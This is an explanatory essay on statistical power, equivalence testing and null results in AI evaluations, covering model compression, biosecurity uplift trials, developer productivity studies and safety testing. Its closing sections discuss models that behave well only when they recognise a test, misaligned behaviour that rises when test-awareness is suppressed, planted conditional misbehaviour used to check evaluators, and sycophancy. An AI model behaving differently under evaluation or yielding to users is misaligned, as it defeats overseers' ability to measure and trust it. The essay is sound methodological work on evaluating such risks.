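An evaluator who overlooks the grouping will report 81% power to detect the difference the company cares about. A correct test has 38%, because the 1,800 prompts carry as much information as 600 independent ones. The mistaken test would also give a significant difference between equally good models 26% of the time, and would wrongly exclude a true difference of 2.8 points 17% of the time, although both rates should be 5%.

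Because a model's answers vary, the evaluator may ask each question K times and average the results. This removes some of the randomness in the answers, but not the chance involved in which prompts the evaluator picked:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{prompts}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}}$$

The two V terms are the variance of the true difference from prompt to prompt and the variance from one answer to the next. If each makes up half of the 0.05 in the example with independent prompts, asking each prompt ten times reduces the standard error from 0.53 to 0.39 points. More repetitions could not reduce it below 0.37. Someone who counted the 18,000 answers per model as 18,000 independent prompts would wrongly report a standard error of 0.17.

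### Equal scores and different answers

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used published results for individual questions to collect 1,707 comparisons between an original model and a compressed copy. The median gap in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong was 12%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so the score did not change.

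A benchmark score can therefore support a claim that two models are equally accurate, but not that they behave the same way. The number of questions needed to test for equal accuracy depends on how often the models disagree. Compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 14% of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 5% of questions from GPQA, which is harder. At these rates, Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 2,164 MMLU questions but only 749 GPQA questions.

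Most of the 1,707 comparisons were too small to settle anything. About 71% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

### An audit of compression claims

Singh then audited published claims that compression does no appreciable harm. The audit covered research papers on compression methods, official pages for compressed models, and documentation from companies that make software for running them. A source qualified if its text or a table caption said, in words from a list fixed beforehand, that a compressed model was as good as the original or negligibly different. Singh had already collected five of the quotations before writing these rules. Singh aimed to include every qualifying claim and fixed the list at 17 claims before calculating any results. Singh later dropped one because its quotation came from a table cell and appeared nowhere in the text, which left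 16.

For each claim, the audit asked three things:

- How small a difference could the evaluation detect with 80% power? This is the minimum detectable effect, 2.8 × √(p_d/n).
- Did it include enough questions for an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points?
- Did the source publish the result for each question, so that others could run a paired test?

For the second, Singh used the formula

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times p_d}{0.02^2}$$

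None of the sources reported p_d, so Singh took it from the most similar comparisons in the collection and checked whether the verdict stayed the same across the middle half of their p_d values.

None of the 16 sources named a margin in advance. Ten described the difference only in words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured number, such as the percentage of its original score that a compressed model retained. None published question-by-question results for the tasks the claim was about, although three did for other tasks. Five claims could not be assessed. Two came from sources that gave their main evidence only as a chart, and another concerned image captions, which have no right or wrong answers to compare.

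Of the remaining 11 evaluations, only one had too few questions. It came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, and had 1,838 questions where the formula required 2,010. This result depends on the borrowed value of p_d, since the requirement ranges from 1,364 to 4,328 across the middle half of similar comparisons. The smallest differences that the other ten evaluations could detect ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 points.

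For ten days, an earlier version of Singh's audit gave 4 of 12 claims the verdict "underpowered for its own assertion". That version used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, so if a paper had measured a loss of 0.15 points, its data had to show that the loss was below 0.15. Singh rightly withdrew the verdict, because a measured result is not a margin that the authors chose. A claim with no margin of its own can't be underpowered by its own standard, so the audit supports no figure for the share of claims that are.

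The final verdict may be too lenient, however. Singh describes the formula as giving the equivalence test 80% power if the models are equally accurate, but it gives only 60%, because 80% is the chance of excluding a 2-point loss and an equivalence test must also exclude a 2-point gain. Reaching 80% power requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula, which raises every requirement by 39%. The GPTQ paper's 1,838 questions would then be too few even for the lowest requirement in the range, 1,890, while the other ten would still pass. Singh's threshold is reasonable if the claim is only that compression does no harm.

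The margin matters more. A compressed model that loses 2 points on a benchmark is not really "near-lossless". Singh's figures imply that 5 of the 11 evaluations had too few questions for a margin of half a point, and the corrected formula raises that to 7.

### Compressing the model more than once

The audit counted only questions, which is the right unit for a claim about one compressed model. A paper about a compression method makes a broader claim, because others will use the method to produce new compressed models. GPTQ and another compression method, AWQ, both use a random sample of text to decide how to round the model's parameters, and a different sample produces a different compressed model.

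Singh measured how much this matters by compressing four models five times with each method, using the same text samples for both. Singh then tested the compressed models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the text sample. With Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, AWQ was always ahead, but its lead ranged from 0.9 to 9.1 points.

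MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error from sampling questions is small. More questions would measure each compressed model more precisely, but would not show how the next one will perform. A developer who compresses a model once and finds no difference on MMLU has a sample of one for the conclusion that the method is harmless.

### What has changed in practice

Singh reports that Kübler and colleagues (2026) have added a paired significance test to the software that researchers already use to run benchmarks. The test checks whether a model has got worse. It makes the right standard error easier to obtain, but users can still mistake a non-significant result for equivalence. Singh wants developers to also name a margin, run an equivalence test, report how many answers changed, compare the number of questions with the number required, and publish the result for each question.

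The audit can't show whether Miller's guide helped, because its seven research papers all date from 2022 to 2024. Some recent papers do report how large an effect their null results leave possible, but in different ways.

### Null results from 2026

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave AI agents private clues and let them trade in prediction markets to see whether prices would come to reflect everyone's information. Letting the agents exchange messages, telling them to plan ahead and changing the number of trading rounds had no statistically significant effect on how well they did.

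Authors often report a minimum detectable effect with such a result, but non-significance alone does not exclude an effect of that size. Neyman's condition implies that it excludes only effects of at least 3.6 standard errors, whereas the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. A reader who knows only the minimum detectable effect and that the result was not significant can therefore exclude only effects at least 1.29 times that minimum. For example, if the minimum detectable change in the market price were 0.10, the reader could exclude changes of 0.13 or more.

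The first wave of the experiment had 1,772 markets, but the traders came from only eight language models, arranged in twelve teams. Markets are a suitable unit for a claim about those eight models, but a claim about AI agents in general has a small sample, because the unit is then the model.

Galanis treats the null results as confirming the theory that rational traders will pool their information whether or not they talk or plan ahead. But the theory also implies that they will do so in every version of the task, and in the hardest version the agents did not. At least some agents were not trading as the theory assumes, so the messages may have made no difference for some other reason.

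*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports an upper bound on how well eight language models detect changes to their own internal computations. Ferrara altered the computations and asked the models whether anything had changed. He scored the reports by AUROC, the probability that a model's report points more strongly to a change after a real alteration than after a sham one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models scored about 0.5007, and the data exclude an advantage over guessing of 0.15 percentage points or more. For yes-or-no answers, this means the models said "yes" less than 0.3 percentage points more often after a real alteration than after a sham one.

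A bound this tight is surprising for 11,216 pairs. If the pairs are independent and the answers are yes or no, the models must have answered differently after the real and the sham alteration in only about 1% of pairs. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer every time, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. But its stated confidence was lower after real alterations, with an AUROC of 0.647, so the null result applies to the models' answers and not to all of their output.

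Two positive controls make the result more convincing. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such alterations correctly identified all 100 real ones and all 100 shams, so the test could detect a model that reported them. A simple classifier that read the internal activations of two of the models detected the alterations with 96% and 75% accuracy, so those activations contained information about the alterations.

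The bound applies to the average over all eight models, though. If each model accounted for an equal share of the trials and only one had any ability, its advantage could be as large as 1.2 points.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when researchers replace a language model that grades research proposals with a newer version. The new version of one judge, Qwen, gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the old one. If the versions disagreed only because one had more information, giving both the same facts about each proposal should close the gap. Across 128 proposals and two families of judge, this narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data exclude a reduction of 0.143 or more. For Qwen, 0.143 standard deviations is about 0.2 points, compared with scores that ranged from 3 to 8 for one set of proposals.

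Zhang and Yang call these figures exclusion bounds rather than claims of equivalence, because the margins came from the data. An exclusion bound is enough here, because their hypothesis implied that the gap would close completely, and the bound rules that out. The bound does not rule out an explanation based on knowledge, because the facts they supplied covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found in the proposals. Proposals are the right unit for a claim about these judges, and Zhang and Yang do not generalise to other updates.

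Zhang and Yang are less careful about one replication. An earlier test on 55 proposals found that describing a proposal's defects to both versions closed the gap by 0.214 standard deviations more than a mismatched description did. The replication, with a third judge and 33 proposals, estimated this difference at −0.082, and they write that it "killed" the earlier finding. But the 95% interval ran from −0.493 to 0.329, which includes 0.214, and the replication had only about 27% power to detect an effect that large. Their appendix more accurately calls the result inconclusive.

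*Memory Canonicalization* shows another way to get a null result that rules out very little. Rewriting stored memories made different models agree more about their emotional tone, raising the paper's consistency score by 0.050 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.086). The improvement was no longer significant after a correction for six comparisons, which raised the standard of proof but did not change the estimate. The paper presents the result as exploratory.

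Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that language models lose track of long sequences of operations because of their architecture. They set two thresholds for the gain from further training on solutions of the best length. The gain should be less than 3 percentage points if the architecture is the cause, and at least 5 if models merely prefer the wrong length of reasoning. They measured a gain of 0.9 points.

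The observed gain fits their prediction, but whether the data exclude a gain of 3 or 5 points depends on how much results vary between training runs. With only three runs, the one-sided 5% upper bound is 2.92 standard errors above the average, instead of 1.645, because three runs give a poor estimate of that variation. For an average gain of 0.9 points, the standard deviation between runs would have to be below about 1.2 points to exclude 3, and below about 2.4 to exclude 5. Testing each trained model on thousands of extra puzzles would not make up for having so few runs.

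No opponent had predicted a gain of at least 5 points either. Guo and colleagues say that they chose the figure themselves, that it is roughly the average gain their twelve models showed in another part of the study, and that the paper whose account they were extending gives no such number. Excluding 5 points would refute only their version of the rival theory, because someone who held that theory could expect a gain of 2 points without contradicting anything they had said.

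### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

A benchmark that is too easy or too hard can produce a very precise null result that reveals little about capability. Suppose the new model is better than the old one by the same amount on every question, so that its odds of a correct answer are 2.7 times as high. The gap in their scores depends on how hard the questions are:

| Old model's score | New model's score | Difference (points) |
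|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

At 99% accuracy, both models get almost everything right, so the difference between them nearly disappears, as does most of the random variation. With 1,800 separate questions per model, the standard error is less than 0.3 points. An equivalence test with a margin of 2 points would almost always declare the models equivalent, although one would beat the other by 23 points on a harder test. The test would be correct that the scores on that benchmark are within 2 points of each other, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the models are equally able.

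The prediction markets had both problems. In the two easier versions of the task, the median price of the correct outcome was close to 1, so letting agents exchange messages could hardly improve it. In the hardest version, the median price was 0.5, which is no better than guessing. When Galanis repeated the experiment, more capable models did better on the three easier versions but about as badly on the hardest. Comparing success rates would not have shown that their mistakes had changed, because markets that had strongly favored the wrong outcome now tended to stay near 0.5.

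A scoring method can create the same problem even when the questions are suitably difficult. The new version of the Mistral judge that Zhang and Yang tested gave 93% of proposals the same score. A researcher who used it to compare two ways of writing proposals would probably find almost no difference, with a small standard error. Yet the judge wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the instructions partly restored the spread of its scores.

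Singh found a similar fault in the program that extracts final answers from a model's text. Changing one setting raised a model's GSM8K score from 23% to 57% on the same outputs. If the faulty setting missed the same share of correct answers from two models, it would shrink a 5-point difference between them to about 2 points.

A positive control, here a third model that developers know is somewhat weaker, can reveal these problems. If it scores the same as the other two, the benchmark cannot distinguish models at that level, and adding more questions of the same kind will not help.

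## Null results in AI safety evaluations and human trials

A significance test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims an effect. When the predicted effect is a harm, this favours the developer, although missing a real harm may be far worse than raising a false alarm. A developer who wants to release a model should instead have to show that the harm is small, at an error rate that reflects how serious a mistake would be.

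Suppose the company thinks beforehand that the new model is equally likely to be as good as the old one or exactly 2.8 points worse. It minimises its expected costs by releasing the model only when the likelihood ratio for zero against 2.8 exceeds the cost of releasing a worse model divided by the cost of a needless delay. With 1,800 prompts per model, this gives:

| Cost of releasing a worse model, compared with a needless delay | Release if the observed difference is below | Chance of releasing a worse model | Chance of delaying an equally good one |
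|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.96 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Equal | 1.4 | 8% | 8% |
| 20 times | 0.33 | 0.7% | 37% |

The first row describes a company that releases every model without a statistically significant deterioration. This policy treats a needless delay as five times as bad as releasing a worse model. The policy in the last row is safer but delays more than a third of the good models. More data reduce both risks. With 7,200 prompts per model and the same 20-to-1 weighting, the company would release a worse model 0.04% of the time and delay a good one 1.2% of the time.

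The severity of the failures should also determine the margin. An extra 2.8 failures per hundred may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy summaries, but one extra failure per hundred thousand may be too many if each gives someone a working plan for a weapon.

### OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats

An early dispute about the burden of proof concerned uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts and 50 students on questions about making biological threats. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students.

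OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction for its many comparisons, found no significant differences, and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It reported in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have been significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. This study had one question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. Walsh (2024) says the critics objected mainly to the use of the correction.

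Marcus was right to object to the correction for multiple comparisons. The study had five measures, five tasks and two groups, and correcting for all 50 combinations would lower the significance level to 0.1%. An effect that a one-sided 5% test detects 80% of the time would then reach significance only 27% of the time. That is a large loss of power to accept for fewer false alarms in a study meant to give early warning. OpenAI wrote that false negatives may be much worse than false positives in this kind of work.

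Some of Marcus's own evidence was weaker than he suggested. He noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, versus one of 25 without it. An exact test of those counts gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. But claiming that the uplift was "at most" a certain size required an upper bound, which a non-significant result does not provide. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could detect only very large effects, and that nobody knew how much uplift would be dangerous.

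### A laboratory trial with novices

A later trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models help people carry out laboratory work, not just write about it. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

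Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The one-sided p-value for an improvement was 0.76.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would succeed. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, which would have given the trial about 76% power. Both groups' success rates were much lower than either the assumed or the predicted rates. Using the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Unlike observed power, this calculation uses only the base rate from the data, not the observed effect.

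Nine successes are too few for the normal curve to be reliable, but an exact calculation is possible. Take the total of nine as given, and suppose that language models multiply the odds of success by ψ. The probability that k of the nine successes come from the language-model group is then

$$P(k) \propto \binom{77}{k}\binom{76}{9-k}\,\psi^{k}$$

Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used, is the case where ψ = 1. The upper bound is ψ = 3.02, the value at which four or fewer successes in that group would occur only 5% of the time.

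| Predicted increase in the odds of success | Probability of four or fewer of the nine successes | Excluded at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14.6% | no |
| 2.7 times (12% to 27%, the forecast) | 6.8% | no |
| 2.9 times (18.8% to 40.4%, the planning assumption) | 5.5% | no |
| 4 times | 2.1% | yes |

The primary result therefore narrowly fails to exclude the increase in odds that the trial was designed to detect, but it easily excludes the planned increase in percentage points. If we allow a 2.5% error rate for each group, the exact bounds on the true success rates are at most 12.8% for the language-model group and at least 2.2% for the internet group. The increase is then at most about 11 points, about half the planned 21.6.

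These results are compatible because the tasks were harder than expected. The prediction that a quarter of novices with language models would succeed was wrong, but the prediction that the models would double a novice's odds of success may still be right. The second prediction is at least as important for estimating how many more people could misuse biology.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. It estimates that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that they help at all. The abstract says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. Because the interval includes a doubling, that summary is fair only if a doubling would not count as substantial.

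The pooled estimate relies partly on results from easier tasks such as cell culture, where 68.8% of the language-model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. It applies to the core sequence only to the extent that models help similarly with the harder tasks. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The bounds apply to the models participants used, which included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, and no reanalysis of 2025 data can show what a novice could do with a 2026 model. By July 2026, Anthropic was treating its new Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping to synthesise known chemical or biological weapons, which doesn't conflict with the trial because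 participants used earlier models.

The type of task matters as well as the date. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) on biology tasks done at a computer. The laboratory trial excludes an increase that large for its core sequence (exact p = 0.018), so applying the computer result directly to laboratory work would have given a wrong forecast.

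### A forecast speed-up and an observed slowdown

A prediction can miss by more when the estimate has the opposite sign. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers working on large software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers forecast that the tools would reduce their working time by 24%, while machine learning experts forecast a 38% reduction and economics experts 39%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

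The research organisation METR, which ran the trial, gives a 95% interval of a 2% to 39% increase in completion time. This implies a standard error of about 0.08 on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios of times, and puts the programmers' own forecast 5.7 standard errors from the estimate. The interval excludes all three forecasts, and it also excludes zero, so the result is significant. The trial covered 16 programmers using early-2025 tools, and Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't imply that AI is useless in other settings or that later systems won't speed up the same work.

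In a February follow-up, METR (2026) reported a second experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study:

| Group | Estimated change in working time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

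The interval for the new programmers excludes a 24% reduction, but METR calls these data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The study therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. If the missing tasks were a third of all the work and AI halved the time they took, a 4% saving on the rest would become a 19% saving overall. A larger sample selected in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

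### A threshold claim without an error rate

In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" of AI research. If we take the threshold to be a sustained doubling of the pace of research, Anthropic is claiming that an effect is below a stated size. To attach an error rate to that claim, it would need an estimate of the acceleration and a standard error.

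Anthropic gives a different kind of reason. It compares Opus 5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and says that Opus 5 is "not close to substituting for" its researchers and engineers. That is relevant evidence, but an AI system could double a research team's output without being able to replace anyone on it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument about an earlier model. It lists the evidence METR considered, including Anthropic's published reports, early results on a coding benchmark, general impressions from public use, an internal review and some results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Experts can reasonably combine such evidence into a judgement, but that judgement has no known error rate, such as 5%. "We did not find a twofold acceleration" would mean little unless readers knew how likely the monitoring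 was to reveal one.

Surveys are a poor substitute for trials. The programmers in the 2025 trial believed afterwards that AI had reduced the time their work took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had made them three times as fast, while median estimates of the change in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the trial's result, gave the lowest estimates of the change in value of any group in the survey.

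Even a good measurement of coding speed would leave a second step. In July METR (2026) set out a formula for converting a coding speed-up into a researcher's overall gain:

$$U = \left[\beta\,g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other kinds of research work. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI made it three times as fast, the answer depends on σ:

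| σ | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 2.2 times |

METR does not know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it tests a range, and the same coding speed-up can fall below, on or above a twofold threshold depending on the value used. Anthropic could exclude a doubling by randomly assigning tasks or teams to work with or without AI, calculating an upper bound on g, and showing that U stays below 2 for every plausible σ. Even then, U would measure only researchers' output, while the pace of AI progress also depends on computing power. The company's conclusion may well be correct, but without such a study readers cannot tell how often a process like this would miss a real doubling.

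### A confirmed null and an unresolved one

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give way when a user disagrees with it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested whether it depends on where the instruction about the answer's format appears. They moved the instruction from the user's objection to the original question and measured the change in how often the model adopted the user's answer. For one model, Qwen3-4B, they obtained two results that they classified differently:

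| | Free-form questions | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 196 | 36 |
| Change (points) | +0.7 | −7.8 |
| Margin (points) | ±4.5 | ±15.2 |
| Classification | confirmed null | unresolved |

For the free-form questions, they had set the margin of 4.5 points in advance, and the equivalence test passed with a p-value of 0.04. This implies a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 90% interval from roughly −2.9 to 4.3. For the multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues rightly refuse to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. (They give its p-value as 0.10 in one table and 0.017 in another, so it may not even be non-significant.)

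The stated reason for the wider multiple-choice margin is that there were fewer questions. But a margin that grows as the sample shrinks reflects the study's precision, not how large an effect must be to matter. The margin of 15.2 points is also larger than any reduction the sample could have shown. The model gave way 7.8% of the time with the instruction in its original place and never after the move, so the rate fell by the most it could, 7.8 points.

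The confirmed null covers only how often the model adopts the user's answer overall, so it doesn't show that the instruction's position has no effect. This rate combines cases in which the model gives up a correct answer, which is harmful, with cases in which it accepts a valid correction. After the move, Qwen3-4B gave up correct answers less often (28.8% of the time, down from 32.8%) but adopted the user's answer slightly more often overall, so it must have accepted more valid corrections. An evaluator concerned about harm would need a separate upper bound for cases in which the model gives up a correct answer.

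### No failures in 300 trials

The most reassuring null result in a safety evaluation is to test a model many times and see no failures at all. The estimated failure rate is then zero, and so is the usual standard error, which makes the formula √(p(1−p)/n) useless. The upper bound comes directly from the probability of seeing no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p that makes it 5%:

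$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is 1%, which would allow about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
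|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Zero failures in 300 trials puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate, but the true rate may be zero. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses, or about 100 times in a million, would still get through 300 trials without a failure 97% of the time. If even a few failures in a million uses would be a disaster, 300 clean trials provide almost no evidence about whether the model is safe enough.

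Power and severity are also equal in this case. A test that treats any failure as an alarm has a 95% chance of detecting a 1% failure rate in 300 trials. Zero failures is the lowest possible result, so observing it adds nothing to the power calculation.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. Higher stakes also call for a lower error rate. At the 1% level, no failures in 300 trials gives a bound of about 4.6/n, or 1.5%. Dependence between the trials also raises the bound. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the model always treats the rewordings alike, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials and a bound of nearly 10%.

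The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A malicious user may try hundreds of approaches and keep the one that works, rather than drawing prompts at random. A model with a low average failure rate may still fail every time on a particular prompt.

### When the test understates the harm

All these bounds apply to the behaviour that the evaluator measured. Let s be the failure rate under test divided by the failure rate in the real situation. The bound on the real rate is then

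$$\text{upper bound on the real rate} \approx \frac{3}{n \times s}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate depends on s, the share of failures that the test brings out. The bound is 1% if s is 1, 2% if s is 0.5 and 10% if s is 0.1. If s could be zero, there is no bound. The value of s is an auxiliary assumption that needs its own evidence, because more trials provide no information about it.

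One reason s may be low is weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what the model can do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and some barely used the models. Hong and colleagues note that heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the odds ratio for usage was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so this result is also inconclusive. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and some may have used them more because they were struggling.

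Hong and colleagues partly addressed this doubt by switching off the models' safety classifiers, which might have blocked useful answers. In OpenAI's study, only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal. To address elicitation more fully, researchers could add a group that gets extensive training and the best available tools. If that group does no better than the others, and the upper bound on its advantage is small, poor elicitation becomes a less likely explanation. A positive control would also help. People who already know how to get good laboratory advice from the models should succeed more often with them than without them.

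Even when a model performs at its best, a trial can mislead if its tasks are unrepresentative. The laboratory trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and tested the steps separately instead of as one continuous project. Language models might help more or less with the work that was left out or with a continuous project, and the trial's upper bound doesn't cover either. Researchers can reduce this doubt by listing the tasks that a real project requires and sampling from the whole list. Where participants choose the tasks, as in METR's experiments, researchers also need to record which tasks they withheld. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people avoid working without AI.

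The hardest doubt to answer is whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. A model that behaves well only during evaluations could pass 3 million trials and still fail in use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The ordinary test had understated those behaviours, and the size of the increase gives an estimate of s, though a rough one, because interfering with a model's internal computations may change its behaviour for other reasons. Researchers can check for this by making an equally large but unrelated change to those computations and seeing whether misaligned behaviour increases by the same amount.

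Another check is to train a model to misbehave only when it sees no signs of a test, then give it to evaluators who do not know what it has learned. If they miss the misbehaviour, their null results for other models deserve little weight. Catching it supports their methods only for models that recognise tests in a similar way.

Behaviour outside planned tests can also change an assessment. Anthropic reported increased uncertainty when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, after disclosures of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. An incident like this can show that a failure is possible even if no earlier trial found one. The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how many uses were monitored and how likely the monitoring was to detect a failure.

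Comparing failure rates in tests and in monitored real use would measure s most directly, but this requires a very large sample when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 10,000 real conversations and not at all in 300 test conversations, chance alone could explain the difference, so the evaluator still cannot tell whether the model behaves differently when tested.
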